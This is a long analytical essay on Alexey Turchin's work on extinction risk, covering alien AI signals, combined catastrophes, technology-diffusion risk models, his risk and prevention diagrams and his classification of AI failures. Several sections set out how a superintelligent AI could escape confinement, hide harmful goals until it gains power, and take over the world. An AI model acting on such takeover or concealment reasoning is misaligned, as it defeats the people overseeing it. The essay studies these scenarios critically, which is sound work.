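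Turchin kept the scenario and later stated its assumptions more openly. In *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, Turchin (2010) named two premises, first that other civilisations exist at distances that allow radio contact but rule out travel, which he put at a thousand to a million light years, and second that AI is possible as a self-evolving program on a classical computer. The first premise avoids the objection about robots by assuming that they could never make the journey, but he gave a good reason to doubt that in 2008. *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018), the version in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, lists more conditions, including that the seed AI is small and that physical travel is slow.

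Turchin also leaves a tension unresolved in the 2008 article. He bases the attack scenario on the Copernican principle, the idea that we should assume we are ordinary observers and ours is an ordinary civilisation. Yet he then argues that we are probably the only civilisation in sight. These claims are compatible if he means only that we would be typical of whatever civilisations exist, but then the principle gives us no reason to expect a signal.

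### What could stop it

Turchin says that asking people to stop listening for signals would be useless. He instead recommends that they delay building or running anything they receive until humanity has its own AI, and that they hide the discovery of a dangerous signal, its content and the location of its source.

The second recommendation follows from Turchin's point about the number of recipients, since the danger is modest with ten groups and close to certain with ten thousand. But it conflicts with the rest of his scenario, in which the senders want attention and have a beacon visible for millions of light years. Anyone with a good enough telescope could find the beacon independently. Partial secrecy might even be worse than none, because by his account rivals would read American reassurances as proof of an American advantage.

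The first recommendation has a more serious difficulty. Turchin divides civilisations into naive ones, which have radio telescopes and computers but no AI, and serious ones, whose own powerful AI can resist an attack. The naive stage might last only a few decades. On this view, humanity becomes safe from alien programs by building its own AI, so it must first survive the risk that this AI causes a catastrophe. Turchin does not explain why an AI a few decades old could resist one from a civilisation that might be millions of years ahead. The best reason would be that our AI would already control the computers and factories that the alien AI needed.

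In a paper quoted by Inverse, Michael Hippke and John Learned considered the same danger and gave the opposite advice. They held that we can only destroy such a message or accept the risk. They called the risk "very small (but not zero)" and the potential benefit very large, and strongly encouraged people to read the message. They and Turchin could agree about how an AI might escape and still disagree about what to do, because he thinks that most signals may come from infected civilisations. If he is right, the benefit they hope for is part of what the senders use to lure people into reading the message.

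Turchin says a message could also save us, by warning of an experiment that had destroyed most other civilisations. In that case, SETI would have been the best investment we ever made. But the senders might be trying to keep us away from a useful technology, and the warning would tempt some people to try the experiment. He suggests that matching reports from civilisations in opposite directions would confirm the warning. They would help, but a virus that had spread widely enough could also reach us from opposite directions.

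### Do the routes fail together?

If the ways AI could destroy humanity were independent, blocking one would leave the others as likely as before. They might still all require the same thing to be true, in which case none of them could happen if it were false.

The home-made AI and the alien one have different causes. People could write an AI with the wrong goal without ever detecting a signal, and being careful with their own AI would not stop them from downloading an alien one. The bait that promises power over other recipients adds a third cause, since it resembles a plan to use AI as a weapon. But in Turchin's account, a group that runs the program for this reason loses control of it like everyone else, so only its motive differs.

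From that point on, all three scenarios follow the same few steps, in which a program far more intelligent than people, running on an ordinary computer, escapes and overpowers humanity within weeks. All three depend on this being possible.

This shared premise differs slightly from fast self-improvement. A home-made AI needs self-improvement because people can't write a superintelligence directly. Alien senders might already have one and could transmit it complete in a longer message. Evidence that self-improvement is slow or soon levels off would therefore count heavily against the home-made catastrophe but much less against the alien one. Both still depend on whether such a program could run on our hardware and whether intelligence alone could defeat people who controlled the power supply.

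To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an escaped superintelligence could overpower us, and that if it could, each of three routes has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then 24 per cent, only slightly below the 27 per cent we would get by treating the routes as unrelated, each with a 10 per cent chance. Blocking one route would lower the total to 18 per cent, whereas learning that the shared premise is false would lower it to zero, and learning that it is true would raise it to 49 per cent. On these figures, we would learn much more from research on the premise than from describing another scenario.

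The belief that whoever goes first gets everything drives both the race to run an alien program and the race to build an AI. An agreement that countries trusted enough to slow one race would probably help slow the other.

Some of the dangers do not depend on an AI rapidly improving itself. Turchin's plutonium message requires no AI. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper by Turchin and Denkenberger, also includes failures that need no superintelligence because they happen before an AI starts to improve itself. These failures could happen even if fast self-improvement were impossible, but they come from a paper written ten years after the book.

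Turchin had thought and read about global risks every day for a year before he noticed the danger from SETI, and only afterwards found four other authors who had reached similar conclusions. He already knew the separate parts of the idea, and wrote that it can take a long time to join them.

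## How does the book think AI and other dangers combine?

Turchin has called the combination of dangers a "crucial" idea that he tried to explore in *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*. He made this comment on Brennan's *Combination Existential Risks* (2019), a short post about how several threats could together cause an extinction that none would cause alone. The comment came at least ten years after the book and gives no examples from it, so it shows that combined scenarios were important to the book, but not how the book classified or explained them. Turchin's 2008 posts include a few combinations, and his later work adds others.

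Animal species often die out from a combination of dangers. Brennan points out that poaching and habitat loss together endanger the rhinoceros. The black-footed ferret lost its habitat, and hunting and plague reduced the prairie dogs it eats. Brennan doesn't expect human extinction to follow these cases closely, but they show that a list limited to dangers that could each kill everyone may leave out others that matter.

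### AI as cause, amplifier and remedy

In "Is SETI dangerous?", AI causes the catastrophe by using biotechnology and nanotechnology. The escaped program orders biological materials by post, so it depends on an industry that people have already built. Brennan describes a weaker AI, only somewhat more intelligent than people, that orders a virus from a laboratory. The laboratory makes the virus without recognising that it could cause a pandemic. This catastrophe requires both an AI with bad goals and a careless laboratory, so better screening of orders would prevent it even if nobody knew how to give an AI good goals.

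AI can also make another technology more dangerous without having harmful goals. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, note that progress in AI speeds up discovery in every other field. An AI that did what biologists asked might bring an engineered pandemic years closer. Giving the AI good goals would help less here than in the SETI scenario, because the harm would come from a person's malice or mistake.

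Rivalry between states is the most likely link between AI and nuclear weapons. In 2008, Turchin worried that states might build doomsday machines if their missiles could no longer get through an enemy's defences. AI could put a state in that position by greatly improving its enemy's missile defences, even if the enemy never intended to attack. Other dangers could also lead to an AI catastrophe. In another of Brennan's examples, climate change causes international tension, which leads to an AI arms race, and the race leads someone to deploy a superintelligence with the wrong goals. AI would be the direct cause of the deaths, but a treaty that slowed the race could prevent them.

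The book also presents AI as a remedy. Shovelain and Turchin propose a global control system that would license a limited number of groups to use dangerous technologies and make sure they followed safety rules. It would have to cover the whole Earth and any space colonies, since an exempt territory would attract research banned elsewhere. Narrow AI could do the monitoring, or a superhuman AI could run the system. This would reduce many risks at once but also link them, because if a single system were holding back engineered viruses and hostile AI, its failure would release both.

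### Disasters that follow one another

Two disasters can be fatal together even if neither makes the other more likely. Brennan imagines a nuclear war that kills everyone outside New Zealand. The survivors struggle to adapt, and then a pandemic and several natural disasters reduce their numbers further. Eventually they face Allee effects, the disadvantages of a very small population. They may have trouble finding mates or doing work that needs many people. Turchin uses similar reasoning in his 2008 passage on bunkers.

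The first disaster can also cause the second. In his comment Turchin recommended the work of Seth Baum, who studied a "double catastrophe" with Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra in 2013. They considered a world in which people cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the warming the particles had prevented would arrive quickly, when the survivors were least able to cope with it.

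Other conditions kill nobody directly but make many disasters more likely. Turchin proposed a list of these "second level risks" in the discussion below *a map typology of human extinction risks*, including dangerous systems of belief and the collapse of civilisation. An arms race belongs among them too, partly because it gives people reasons to hide accidents with the weapons they are building. Turchin's comment on Brennan's post adds a broader case, in which all natural resources run short together while technological change accelerates. He thought this combination would be very unstable but didn't say which disaster it would produce.

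### Why dependence matters

Suppose two disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the first would raise the chance of the second to 50 per cent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. So if humanity could survive either disaster but not both, this link makes extinction five times as likely.

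Specialists who studied each disaster separately could miss this. The second disaster can still have a 10 per cent chance overall if its chance is about 5.6 per cent when the first doesn't happen. Both specialists would then correctly report 10 per cent.

The gap widens if survivors recover from one disaster in ten years, so that the two disasters are fatal only if they strike within ten years of each other. Two independent disasters at random times in the same century have about a 19 per cent chance of falling that close together, which reduces the 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. A disaster that sets off another will often do so within months or years, so much more of the 5 per cent would remain.

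Dependence can also make extinction less likely. If either disaster could kill everyone alone, extinction depends on the chance that at least one happens. If each has a 10 per cent chance overall, that chance is 19 per cent when they are independent but 15 per cent in the linked case, because the disasters coincide more often. Links therefore matter most for dangers that we would survive separately. For example, a weaker AI might kill everyone only during a pandemic, while a superintelligence could do so without one.

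### When dangerous technology spreads

Shovelain and Turchin examine another way danger can build up, as more people get access to a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with queries about the mathematics still in the text. They call each person or organisation with access an "agent" and assume every agent has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The agents' motives don't matter in the model, so the chance covers both accidents and deliberate attacks.

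As with the groups that receive an alien signal, the chance that at least one of *n* agents causes a catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*), where *p* is each agent's yearly chance of causing one. With 100 agents, each with a yearly chance of one in 100,000, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 10 per cent after about a century and 95 per cent after about 3,000 years. This version comes from Sotos (2017), who used it to estimate how long technological civilisations last. Shovelain and Turchin object that it keeps the number of agents constant, even though more people can afford technology as it gets cheaper.

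They therefore let the number of agents grow exponentially, as *n*(*t*) = *ae*^(*kt*), where *a* is the initial number and *k* is the growth rate. Falling prices could quickly increase the number of agents. They calculate that halving a price roughly triples the number of buyers if people's ability to pay follows the distribution of wealth in the United States.

In a worked example in "Structure of the Global Catastrophe", the total chance of a catastrophe rises from 1.4 per cent to 14 per cent after four years, 76 per cent after eight and almost 99 per cent after ten. The book calls this period a "dangerous decade" and suggests that it could begin as early as the 2020s.

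The most useful result is that we could be badly wrong about *p*, how dangerous each agent is, and still be roughly right about when the danger becomes serious, as long as the number of agents keeps growing. Dividing *p* by ten delays the whole curve by only about five years, because that growth soon makes up the difference.

The ten-year figure is less secure, for two reasons. First, the example puts the final number of agents into Sotos's formula, as if they had all been present from the first year. The draft includes a query about whether this substitution is allowed. It isn't, because each year's agents should count only for that year, which makes the exponent *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*_*T* instead of *nT*. Second, the number of agents is meant to double every two years, but the growth rate in the formula doubles it about every 1.4 years. With both points corrected, the rise from 1.4 to almost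 99 per cent is still abrupt, but it takes about 16 years.

The draft claims that the probability of a catastrophe grows "at least" double exponentially, which means that the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially. In the version with a constant *p*, the chance of survival eventually falls at a double exponential rate. While the chance of a catastrophe is small, it roughly doubles whenever the number of agents doubles, which is ordinary exponential growth.

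Shovelain and Turchin also consider a technology that becomes more dangerous in each agent's hands. The total chance then rises from 2 per cent to near certainty in less than a year. But their formula for *p* grows so fast that it passes 100 per cent before the end of the third year, and another query is about how to stop this. They admit that an agent would avoid a technology almost sure to kill it, but think that rivalry or ignorance could lead it to use the technology anyway while the risk still looked small.

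The model fits biotechnology better than AI. Cheap equipment and mail-order materials put genetic engineering within reach of many people, although the draft says that most biological catastrophes would not cause extinction. For AI, the draft cites enrolment in machine learning courses, which it says had grown about tenfold a year since 2015. But most people who take such a course will never be able to build a self-improving AI, and the draft concedes that the danger may be spread unevenly among actors. If only a few well-funded companies can build one, *n* is small, and the risk depends on how carefully each company works.

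The draft acknowledges that the model also leaves out interactions between risks, and it leaves open whether to add up the chances of several different catastrophes. Adding is wrong even if the catastrophes are independent, since three with a 50 per cent chance each would give 150 per cent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, but that figure is also wrong if the catastrophes make one another more likely. The model therefore supports the claim that many separate chances of disaster soon produce a large overall chance, but it doesn't test the book's idea that disasters combine.

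### Could a smaller catastrophe prevent a larger one?

If dangerous technology keeps spreading, a smaller catastrophe may happen before anyone is able to kill everybody. Shovelain and Turchin define a smaller global catastrophe as one that stops technological progress for a considerable time without causing extinction. They cite an estimate by Wells (2009) that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as probable as larger ones. If that ratio holds throughout and the first catastrophe of either size ends the process, a smaller one comes first 67 to 75 per cent of the time and a larger one comes first in the remaining cases.

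This protection works only if the number of agents grows slowly enough. If it rises very quickly, several smaller catastrophes could happen together and amount to a global one. Turchin, Green and Denkenberger (2017) had already described a "multipandemic", in which many people release different viruses at about the same time, though no single virus could cause a global catastrophe alone.

The argument also depends heavily on its definition, which counts only disasters that stop progress. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but sped up the development of nuclear weapons, rockets and computers. A limited war today might similarly push governments to develop military AI faster and with fewer checks, which would make a larger catastrophe more likely.

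The 2018 draft is in tension with the idea of combined scenarios, because it describes an early disaster that protects humanity by taking away its ability to build worse weapons. The early disaster in the bunker passage endangers humanity by leaving a few survivors in known places. Which effect is stronger depends on what remains after the disaster. A collapse that destroyed chip factories would make a new superintelligence very unlikely, but stored viruses and nuclear missiles could still kill the survivors.

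### Harms that accumulate

More recent writers have considered how the harms of AI might combine with each other. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI risk, a distinction that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes in its survey of ways to classify AI risks. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

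Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents in critical infrastructure, and lower wages or unemployment.

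Such harms could interact if, for example, a dangerous virus leaked from a laboratory while a cyberattack had shut down hospital computers and most people had stopped believing official advice. A country might cope with any one of these problems alone, but the combination could let the virus spread much further, because each problem disables something people need to deal with the others.

Bales says his model applies when no single actor comes to dominate the world, change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and no AI pursues an unlimited goal regardless of the consequences. The escaped program in Turchin's SETI article violates all three conditions. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is impossible could therefore reject that scenario and still take the polycrisis seriously.

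Kasirzadeh and Bales specify a mechanism that Turchin's 2008 posts leave vague. Kasirzadeh describes a gradual loss of resilience before a shock, while Bales describes the extra damage that comes from interaction. Bales also describes a test that his claim could, in principle, fail. If the combined damage were no greater than the sum of the separate harms, his claim about interaction would be false, though AI might still do great harm. The test would be hard to apply in practice because someone would first have to decide how much damage to attribute to each harm.

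Bales and Turchin also have different endpoints in mind. Bales wants people to take seriously an extreme concentration of power and the gradual disempowerment of humanity, either of which could leave billions of people alive. A global catastrophe in Turchin's sense also requires the last survivors of social collapse to die, and his work on refuges is about that further step.

Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He compares this to NASA studying how a mission might fail without proving that it will, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. This is a reasonable way to find dangers but a poor way to estimate their probability, since AI might also improve cyber defence or help to detect disinformation. He calls Kasirzadeh's work complementary to his own and does not cite Turchin when he sets out the model.

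### Are there too many combinations to assess?

Turchin once listed about 100 possible extinction risks, though he didn't think all of them were dangerous. A list of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Counting the order of events doubles the number of pairs to 9,900, since a war that causes a pandemic is different from a pandemic that causes a war. Nobody can study so many scenarios carefully, and for most of them there is no evidence about how strongly one danger affects the other.

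Another problem with detailed stories is that each added step makes them more vivid but less probable. A writer could connect almost any two dangers with enough steps, but a chain of five events, each with a 50 per cent chance given the ones before, has only about a 3 per cent chance of happening in full.

The best reply is that we don't need to assess every combination, because many work through the same few weaknesses. Suppose we choose five conditions, such as the food supply and trust between governments. For each of the 100 dangers, we could ask how much it would worsen each condition, and how much worse the danger would be if that condition were already poor. That takes 1,000 judgements instead of 9,900, and most would be easier than guessing about a particular pair of dangers.

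Some researchers have started to work this way. *What could go wrong?*, a literature review, describes a report on the features that escalating hazards share. These features include self-propagation, effects that cascade across several systems, the ability to bypass established responses, and the erosion of trust and cooperation. A researcher could look for them in a new technology without first imagining every disaster it might contribute to.

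Quantifying the combinations is harder. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) keeps their number manageable by considering only AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets, up to 2075. It uses a simplified economic model and recommends that later studies include deaths. Leaving deaths out is a serious limitation for studying extinction, because a financial crash can destroy a great deal of wealth without killing many people, and a disaster that killed the last thousand survivors would barely register as an economic loss.

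Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), whose paper is among the references in EA Forum's *compound existential risk*, take another approach. They divide extinction into three necessary stages: a disaster starts, it spreads globally, and everyone who is left dies. The chance of extinction is the chance of the first stage multiplied by the chance of each later stage given the one before it, so halving any of the three chances halves the total.

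A combined scenario fits this scheme because an earlier disaster mostly acts by raising one of the later chances. The scheme also suggests defences that don't depend on predicting the exact sequence. One reader of Brennan's post asked whether anyone had studied how to counter Allee effects, since a solution could help in many combined scenarios. A small community that knew how to keep its numbers up would be more likely to survive whether war, disease or AI had killed everyone else, but it would still have little defence against an AI that kept looking for survivors.

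## How did the list of extinction risks become a set of diagrams?

Turchin traces his diagrams to the 2008 conversation when Aranovich, the geologist reviewing his manuscript, told him about the drilling probe. Turchin suggested that it would be wiser never to build the probe, since it could become the cheapest doomsday weapon in existence and someone could use it to blackmail the world. Aranovich's institute kept the details secret, so Turchin would probably never have found the design by reading.

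Turchin suspected that specialists in other fields knew of more such dangers, but he began with what he already knew instead of asking them first. He wrote that he likes exhaustive lists, and he soon had a list of about 100 extinction risks. He arranged these in a diagram and then asked readers what was missing.

Turchin posted the resulting diagram, a typology of human extinction risks, on 23 June 2015, seven years after the conversation. He doesn't say how much of the list dates from 2008, so an entry on the diagram isn't evidence that the book contains the same risk.

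Turchin had made a similar diagram before the typology. *Roadmap* (Turchin, 2015), which maps ways to prevent extinction, was online by 5 June. By mid-October he had added maps of AI failures, AI safety, the Doomsday argument, digital immortality and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He told one reader that the content was mostly the same as in his prose but that roadmaps attracted more interest. He planned to rearrange his book so that each chapter opened with one.

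### The map of risks

The typology sorts risks mainly by their basic mechanism and the historical period in which they could happen. Turchin also graded each risk as main, possible or hypothetical. To set the periods, he used the inventor Ray Kurzweil's model for forecasting, in which technology improves exponentially and produces "super technologies" around the middle of this century. Turchin later identified these as nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI.

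As an invented example, the mechanism for one row of such a grid could be something that copies itself and spreads. The earliest period would contain a natural plague, which could have struck at any time in our history. A laboratory-designed virus, which needs roughly present technology, would come next, followed by nanorobots that reproduce in the wild. A self-improving AI that copies itself across computer networks would also sit near the end of the row, with the other super technologies.

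AI's column depends on Kurzweil's forecast. If someone built it in 2030, or nobody built it before 2150, it would belong in a different column, though the danger would be the same. AI also spans several periods, because a weak system can fail long before a strong one exists. Turchin gave AI failures their own map less than three weeks later.

Turchin compared the typology to the periodic table and hoped that sorting the risks would help predict new ones. The periodic table made such predictions possible because the properties of the elements repeat in a regular pattern. When the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left a gap below aluminium in 1871, he used the surrounding elements to estimate the missing element's properties, including an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight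 just under 70 and a density of 5.9.

The cells of Turchin's grid aren't connected in any comparable way. A cell may be empty because nobody has thought of the danger or because there isn't one, and we can't tell which from the neighbouring cells. Turchin also drew up the list of mechanisms himself, so a danger that works in some other way has no cell. One reader pointed out that a whole category, voluntary extinction, was missing, and Turchin had not found it by using the grid.

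The grid can still help people think of new risks. Someone who saw volcanic eruptions among the natural risks could ask whether people might one day set one off, which is the kind of danger Turchin heard about from Aranovich. Turchin and Denkenberger later claimed that classifying AI risks had allowed them to identify several new ones. But a specialist has to work out whether a danger suggested by the grid is real.

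The grid also leaves out the interactions between dangers, which are important in the book. Each danger has its own cell, with nowhere to record that a war might make a pandemic more likely. When a reader of the prevention map urged Turchin to think about whole systems, he replied that it might be possible to make a completely different map that way, or something like a tree of scenarios.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) proposed a typology of vulnerabilities (the weaknesses that turn a shock into a catastrophe) and exposures (the ways people end up in its path). This typology would better suit the book's interest in combinations.

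Readers also objected to what the typology included. The reader who complained that it mixed extinction with collapse also said that fascism merely sounded bad and that an entry called "disjunction" looked more like a desirable future than a risk. Turchin promised to put his "second level risks" on a separate line at the bottom, but that wouldn't show which main risks a collapse would make worse.

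The typology also has columns of probabilities for 2030 and 2050. When a reader asked about them, Turchin called the figures "more or less arbitrary" and explained only that he wanted them to total around 50 per cent.

In effect, Turchin chose the total first and divided it among the entries. If he had divided it evenly, each of about 100 risks would have received half a percentage point. Adding a new danger would mean reducing the shares of the others, even though nothing had made them less likely. He also assumed the growth in risk between 2030 and 2050, so the map is not evidence that the danger is rising. He said he would make a separate map of different authors' estimates.

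A reader of the prevention map suggested prediction markets as another way to get numbers. In these markets, people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out, so the bets would be on severe disasters that leave survivors. Turchin rejected the idea because he thought most people's strange beliefs about these risks would dominate the market. Another reader pointed out that people who correctly bet against a very unlikely disaster win almost nothing, so they have little reason to take part. Even with a good market, we would still have to guess how much less likely a pandemic is to kill everyone than to kill half of us.

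### The map of countermeasures

The prevention map arranges plans from top to bottom and time from left to right. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive it, for example in bunkers. Plan C assumes that everyone has died and leaves records about humanity for some later civilisation. Plan D consists of measures unlikely to work. In the version marked 2014–2017, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2014), these include asking aliens for help and living an interesting life so that nobody switches off the simulation we may be in. The map also lists "bad plans", such as depopulation, which Turchin expected to make matters worse.

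In his 2018 paper about the map, Turchin compared this order to nuclear safety engineering, where a second line of defence takes over if the first fails. He puts the plan that acts closest to the cause of the danger first, because people can still try to survive if prevention fails. But people have to prepare all the plans at the same time, because some preparations, such as digging a bunker, can't wait until missiles have been launched.

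Friendly AI has its own row under Plan A. The first step is to study and promote the theory of Friendly AI, raise money for it and slow down other AI projects. The second is to complete the theory, including an account of human values and a full list of ways to create such an AI. In the third step, which Turchin dates to 2025–2050, researchers work on narrow AI and emulations of human minds, try to give machines human values, and promote the theory to every AI developer. In the fourth, from 2050 to 2100, a superintelligent AI takes off quickly, becomes the dominant force on Earth and eliminates suffering, involuntary death and existential risks. On this schedule, researchers should have completed the theory by about 2025, but they still have not agreed on one.

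In the first step of this row, people slow down other AI projects because an AI with the wrong goals could be fatal, and in the last step they rely on an AI to remove every remaining danger. Elsewhere on the map, a narrow AI serves as an expert system for an international police force, and a worldwide AI control system appears alongside defences against asteroids. Turchin also lists creating AI soon, but labels it "bad plan?". One of the plans he labels as definitely bad is choosing how humanity dies out. For that plan, he suggests that an unfriendly AI would be better than a pandemic, apparently because it might preserve a memory of humanity and some human values.

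Turchin acknowledges that the best instrument for preventing catastrophes, a powerful AI, is also the main risk. He wants one because he thinks prevention depends on control, and control depends mostly on predicting the future. But to stop every other danger, the AI would have to take over the world. That means it would have to be a military AI at some stage, and it would have to work the first time, which he considers very unlikely.

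If the attempt failed, the other plans would be of little help. Falling back from Plan A to Plan B therefore works worst against AI, the danger Turchin considered the greatest. A hostile superintelligence would prevent anyone from building a better one, and he thinks a space colony offers very little protection from an AI that can travel along communication lines. He told a reader of the prevention map that people could build refuges from disease and nuclear war but not from AI or nanotechnology.

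In 2018 Turchin preferred a system weaker than a superintelligence. People would first raise awareness of the risks, cooperate internationally and monitor dangers locally, and then create a "super UN" based on world democracy. Later they would equip it with an "AI Nanny", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's name for a system that protects humanity from other dangers. Turchin's version would be a narrow AI for surveillance and prediction that could not improve itself. This avoids the danger of a takeoff, but the system would still have to find and stop any secret project to build a stronger AI. It would also give great power to whoever ran it. Turchin calls the question of who controls the Earth a major global risk in itself, because the contenders could start a world war over it.

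In *plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, a longer explanation of the map, Turchin estimated each plan's chance of preventing an otherwise inevitable catastrophe if it were the only one tried. He gave 10 per cent each to international control, decentralised monitoring and Friendly AI, and 1 per cent each to resilience, space colonies and shelters.

Turchin also hoped that the most effective plan would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this century by a factor of ten, from his estimate of 50 per cent to 5 per cent. That would require a 90 per cent chance of success, which his own figures don't support. A plan with a 10 per cent chance of success would only reduce the risk to 45 per cent. If people carried out all six plans and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9³ × 0.99³, or about 29 per cent, which would still leave a risk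 of about 35 per cent.

The categories also change between versions. Resilience and space colonies belong to Plan A in the longer explanation but to Plan B on the map marked 2014–2017. Friendly AI is a separate plan in the explanation and a form of "world takeover" on the map. These changes matter little in a diagram that collects ideas, but they are another difference between Turchin's maps and the periodic table, where an element's place doesn't depend on who draws the table.

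One reader of the prevention map advised Turchin to replace its dates with labels such as "near future" and "mid-term", because AI could arrive much sooner or later than he expected, which would shift everything after it. Turchin agreed that this was important and had already partly replaced the dates with numbered steps, but the version marked 2014–2017 still gives dates for the third and fourth steps.

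The same reader couldn't see how planetary mining would prevent extinction. Turchin explained that he had added it for people who thought running out of resources was the main risk, and that he didn't believe in space mining without nanotechnology. So we can't assume that he endorsed everything on the map.

### The prizes

Turchin offered his readers 50 dollars for each new way to prevent extinction, with ten prizes in all and a deadline at the end of 2015. Ideas also had to be rational and consistent with modern science, and he decided which ones qualified.

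Turchin offered one prize for the suggestion that he replace the word "robust" with "resilient", and another for better translation between languages. The второй winner asked him to take the prize back, arguing that a single global culture would leave all of humanity vulnerable to the same failures. Another winner had him send 150 dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation, including a prize that a different reader had passed on. Turchin soon reported that he had spent twice his budget. He funded the prizes by selling art, and admitted he was torn between wanting every good idea for the map and having to pay for each one.

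According to Turchin, the competition added 21 ideas from the public to the map, most of them in the block on decentralised monitoring. In the discussion, one reader had called the idea of controlling the whole world extremely dangerous. Turchin asked whether a system could control risks without a central power, as bitcoin works without a central bank. Local police could deal with terrorists, local health authorities could stop diseases, and experts could monitor their own professions. He also raised the main difficulty, which was how such a system could stop a rogue state from building a doomsday machine.

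Some of the suggestions could themselves be dangerous. Turchin offered a prize for a proposal to encourage small groups of amateur biologists, which would help the public understand biotechnology well enough to avoid accidents. Another reader replied that no amount of education would make it safe for anyone to be able to engineer a pandemic in a garage, and pointed to the number of people who cut off their fingers with table saws at home. The proposer then conceded that the groups could cause a catastrophe if a member worked unsafely.

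Turchin offered no prizes for additions to the typology because he feared they would encourage people to be "too creative" in thinking about new risks. He asked readers to send him privately any idea too dangerous to publish, and to tell him only that the idea existed if even describing it would make extinction more likely. He was right to treat the two maps differently, because nobody can take back a workable way of causing extinction, whereas a useless idea for preventing it costs him 50 dollars.

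Yet the prevention map lists "prizes for any risk identified" as a form of decentralised monitoring. The prizes fit Turchin's caution if they reward people who privately report an existing danger, such as a plan to build Aranovich's device, and not people who invent new ones for a competition. Turchin doesn't make that distinction on the map.

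## How did the AI scenarios become a classification by stage of development?

Turchin's map of extinction risks included AI as one of about a hundred dangers, but his next diagram was about AI alone. He presented it in Russian in June 2015, at a Moscow meetup of readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. He then posted an English version on the forum as *A Map*, with text explaining some of the entries. Three years later, he and Denkenberger developed the idea into a journal article.

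The map sorts failures by how far the AI has developed when they happen. An AI could cause human extinction before it starts to improve itself, which Turchin thought unlikely. It could do so during takeoff, while trying to break out of its initial confinement. It could do so after taking over the world, either because its goals are plainly hostile or because someone tried to give it good goals and made a mistake. Finally, it could halt.

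Turchin credited most of the ideas to Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel's blog and a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit, though some were his own. The classification is therefore more clearly his contribution than the scenarios are. He thought anyone working on a theory of Friendly AI would need such a classification, and he explained three of its ideas at length.

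### Do bad goals come before self-improvement?

Goertzel had reasoned that an AI's goals would turn bad before it began to improve itself. People would then have a short period in which the AI had bad goals but could not yet hide them. Turchin found this logical but pointed out that many goals are harmless on a small scale and dangerous on a large one. He wrote that a thousand paperclips are good, a trillion are useless, and 10^30 are an existential risk.

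At a gram each, a trillion paperclips would weigh a million tonnes, which is about as much steel as the world produces in five hours. The larger number of paperclips would weigh about 170 times as much as the Earth. An AI could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible from the start, so its goal would not have to change for it to become dangerous. It would look like a useful factory program to its makers until it had the power to do harm.

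This is a good objection to watching what an AI does and waiting for a warning, but a weaker one to examining its goal. "As many as possible" has no upper limit, and anyone who could read that in the program would see the problem before the AI made its thousandth paperclip. Goertzel's safe period therefore depends on whether people can read an AI's goals or find out what it would do with far more power. Even then, a program that passed inspection could acquire a new fault when it rewrote itself.

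### Why would an AI halt?

AI halting is Turchin's name for the scenario in which an advanced AI stops working after people have come to depend on it. He took the idea from hitthelimit, whose author thought it might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. If every sufficiently complex AI halts, perhaps none lasts long enough for us to notice. Turchin did not think this fully explained the paradox.

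Turchin gave a simplified version of the argument and expected the blogger to disagree with it. In this version, an AI that improves itself becomes able to solve problems of any complexity in a finite time, so it will achieve any set of goals in a finite time and then have nothing left to do. The obvious objection is that some goals, such as keeping people safe, have no end. Turchin replied that the AI might find a way to ensure that such a goal would still be met after it stopped. He added that this would not be an existential risk if the goals were right.

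The argument fails at its first step, because greater intelligence does not make every problem solvable. Some tasks need more energy than is available, and some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. A finite time could also be a trillion years. The reply about endless goals is also weak, because whatever kept people safe after the AI stopped would have to respond to new dangers, so it would probably have to be another AI.

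Turchin also thought that an AI might halt for philosophical reasons. It might conclude that everything possible already exists, so the number of paperclips is infinite and nothing can change it. He called this example simplistic, but took more seriously the point that facts about the world cannot establish what anyone ought to do, a thought that he says nearly killed him when he was 16. Pain, instinct and emotion keep people acting regardless of logic. An AI that could edit its own source code might have nothing comparable, and might simplify an arbitrary goal until nothing was left of it.

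But the gap between facts and goals is no reason to expect an AI to stop, because it could not derive "stop" from the facts any more than it could derive "make paperclips". A program can also act on a goal without first proving that the goal is correct, as a thermostat does.

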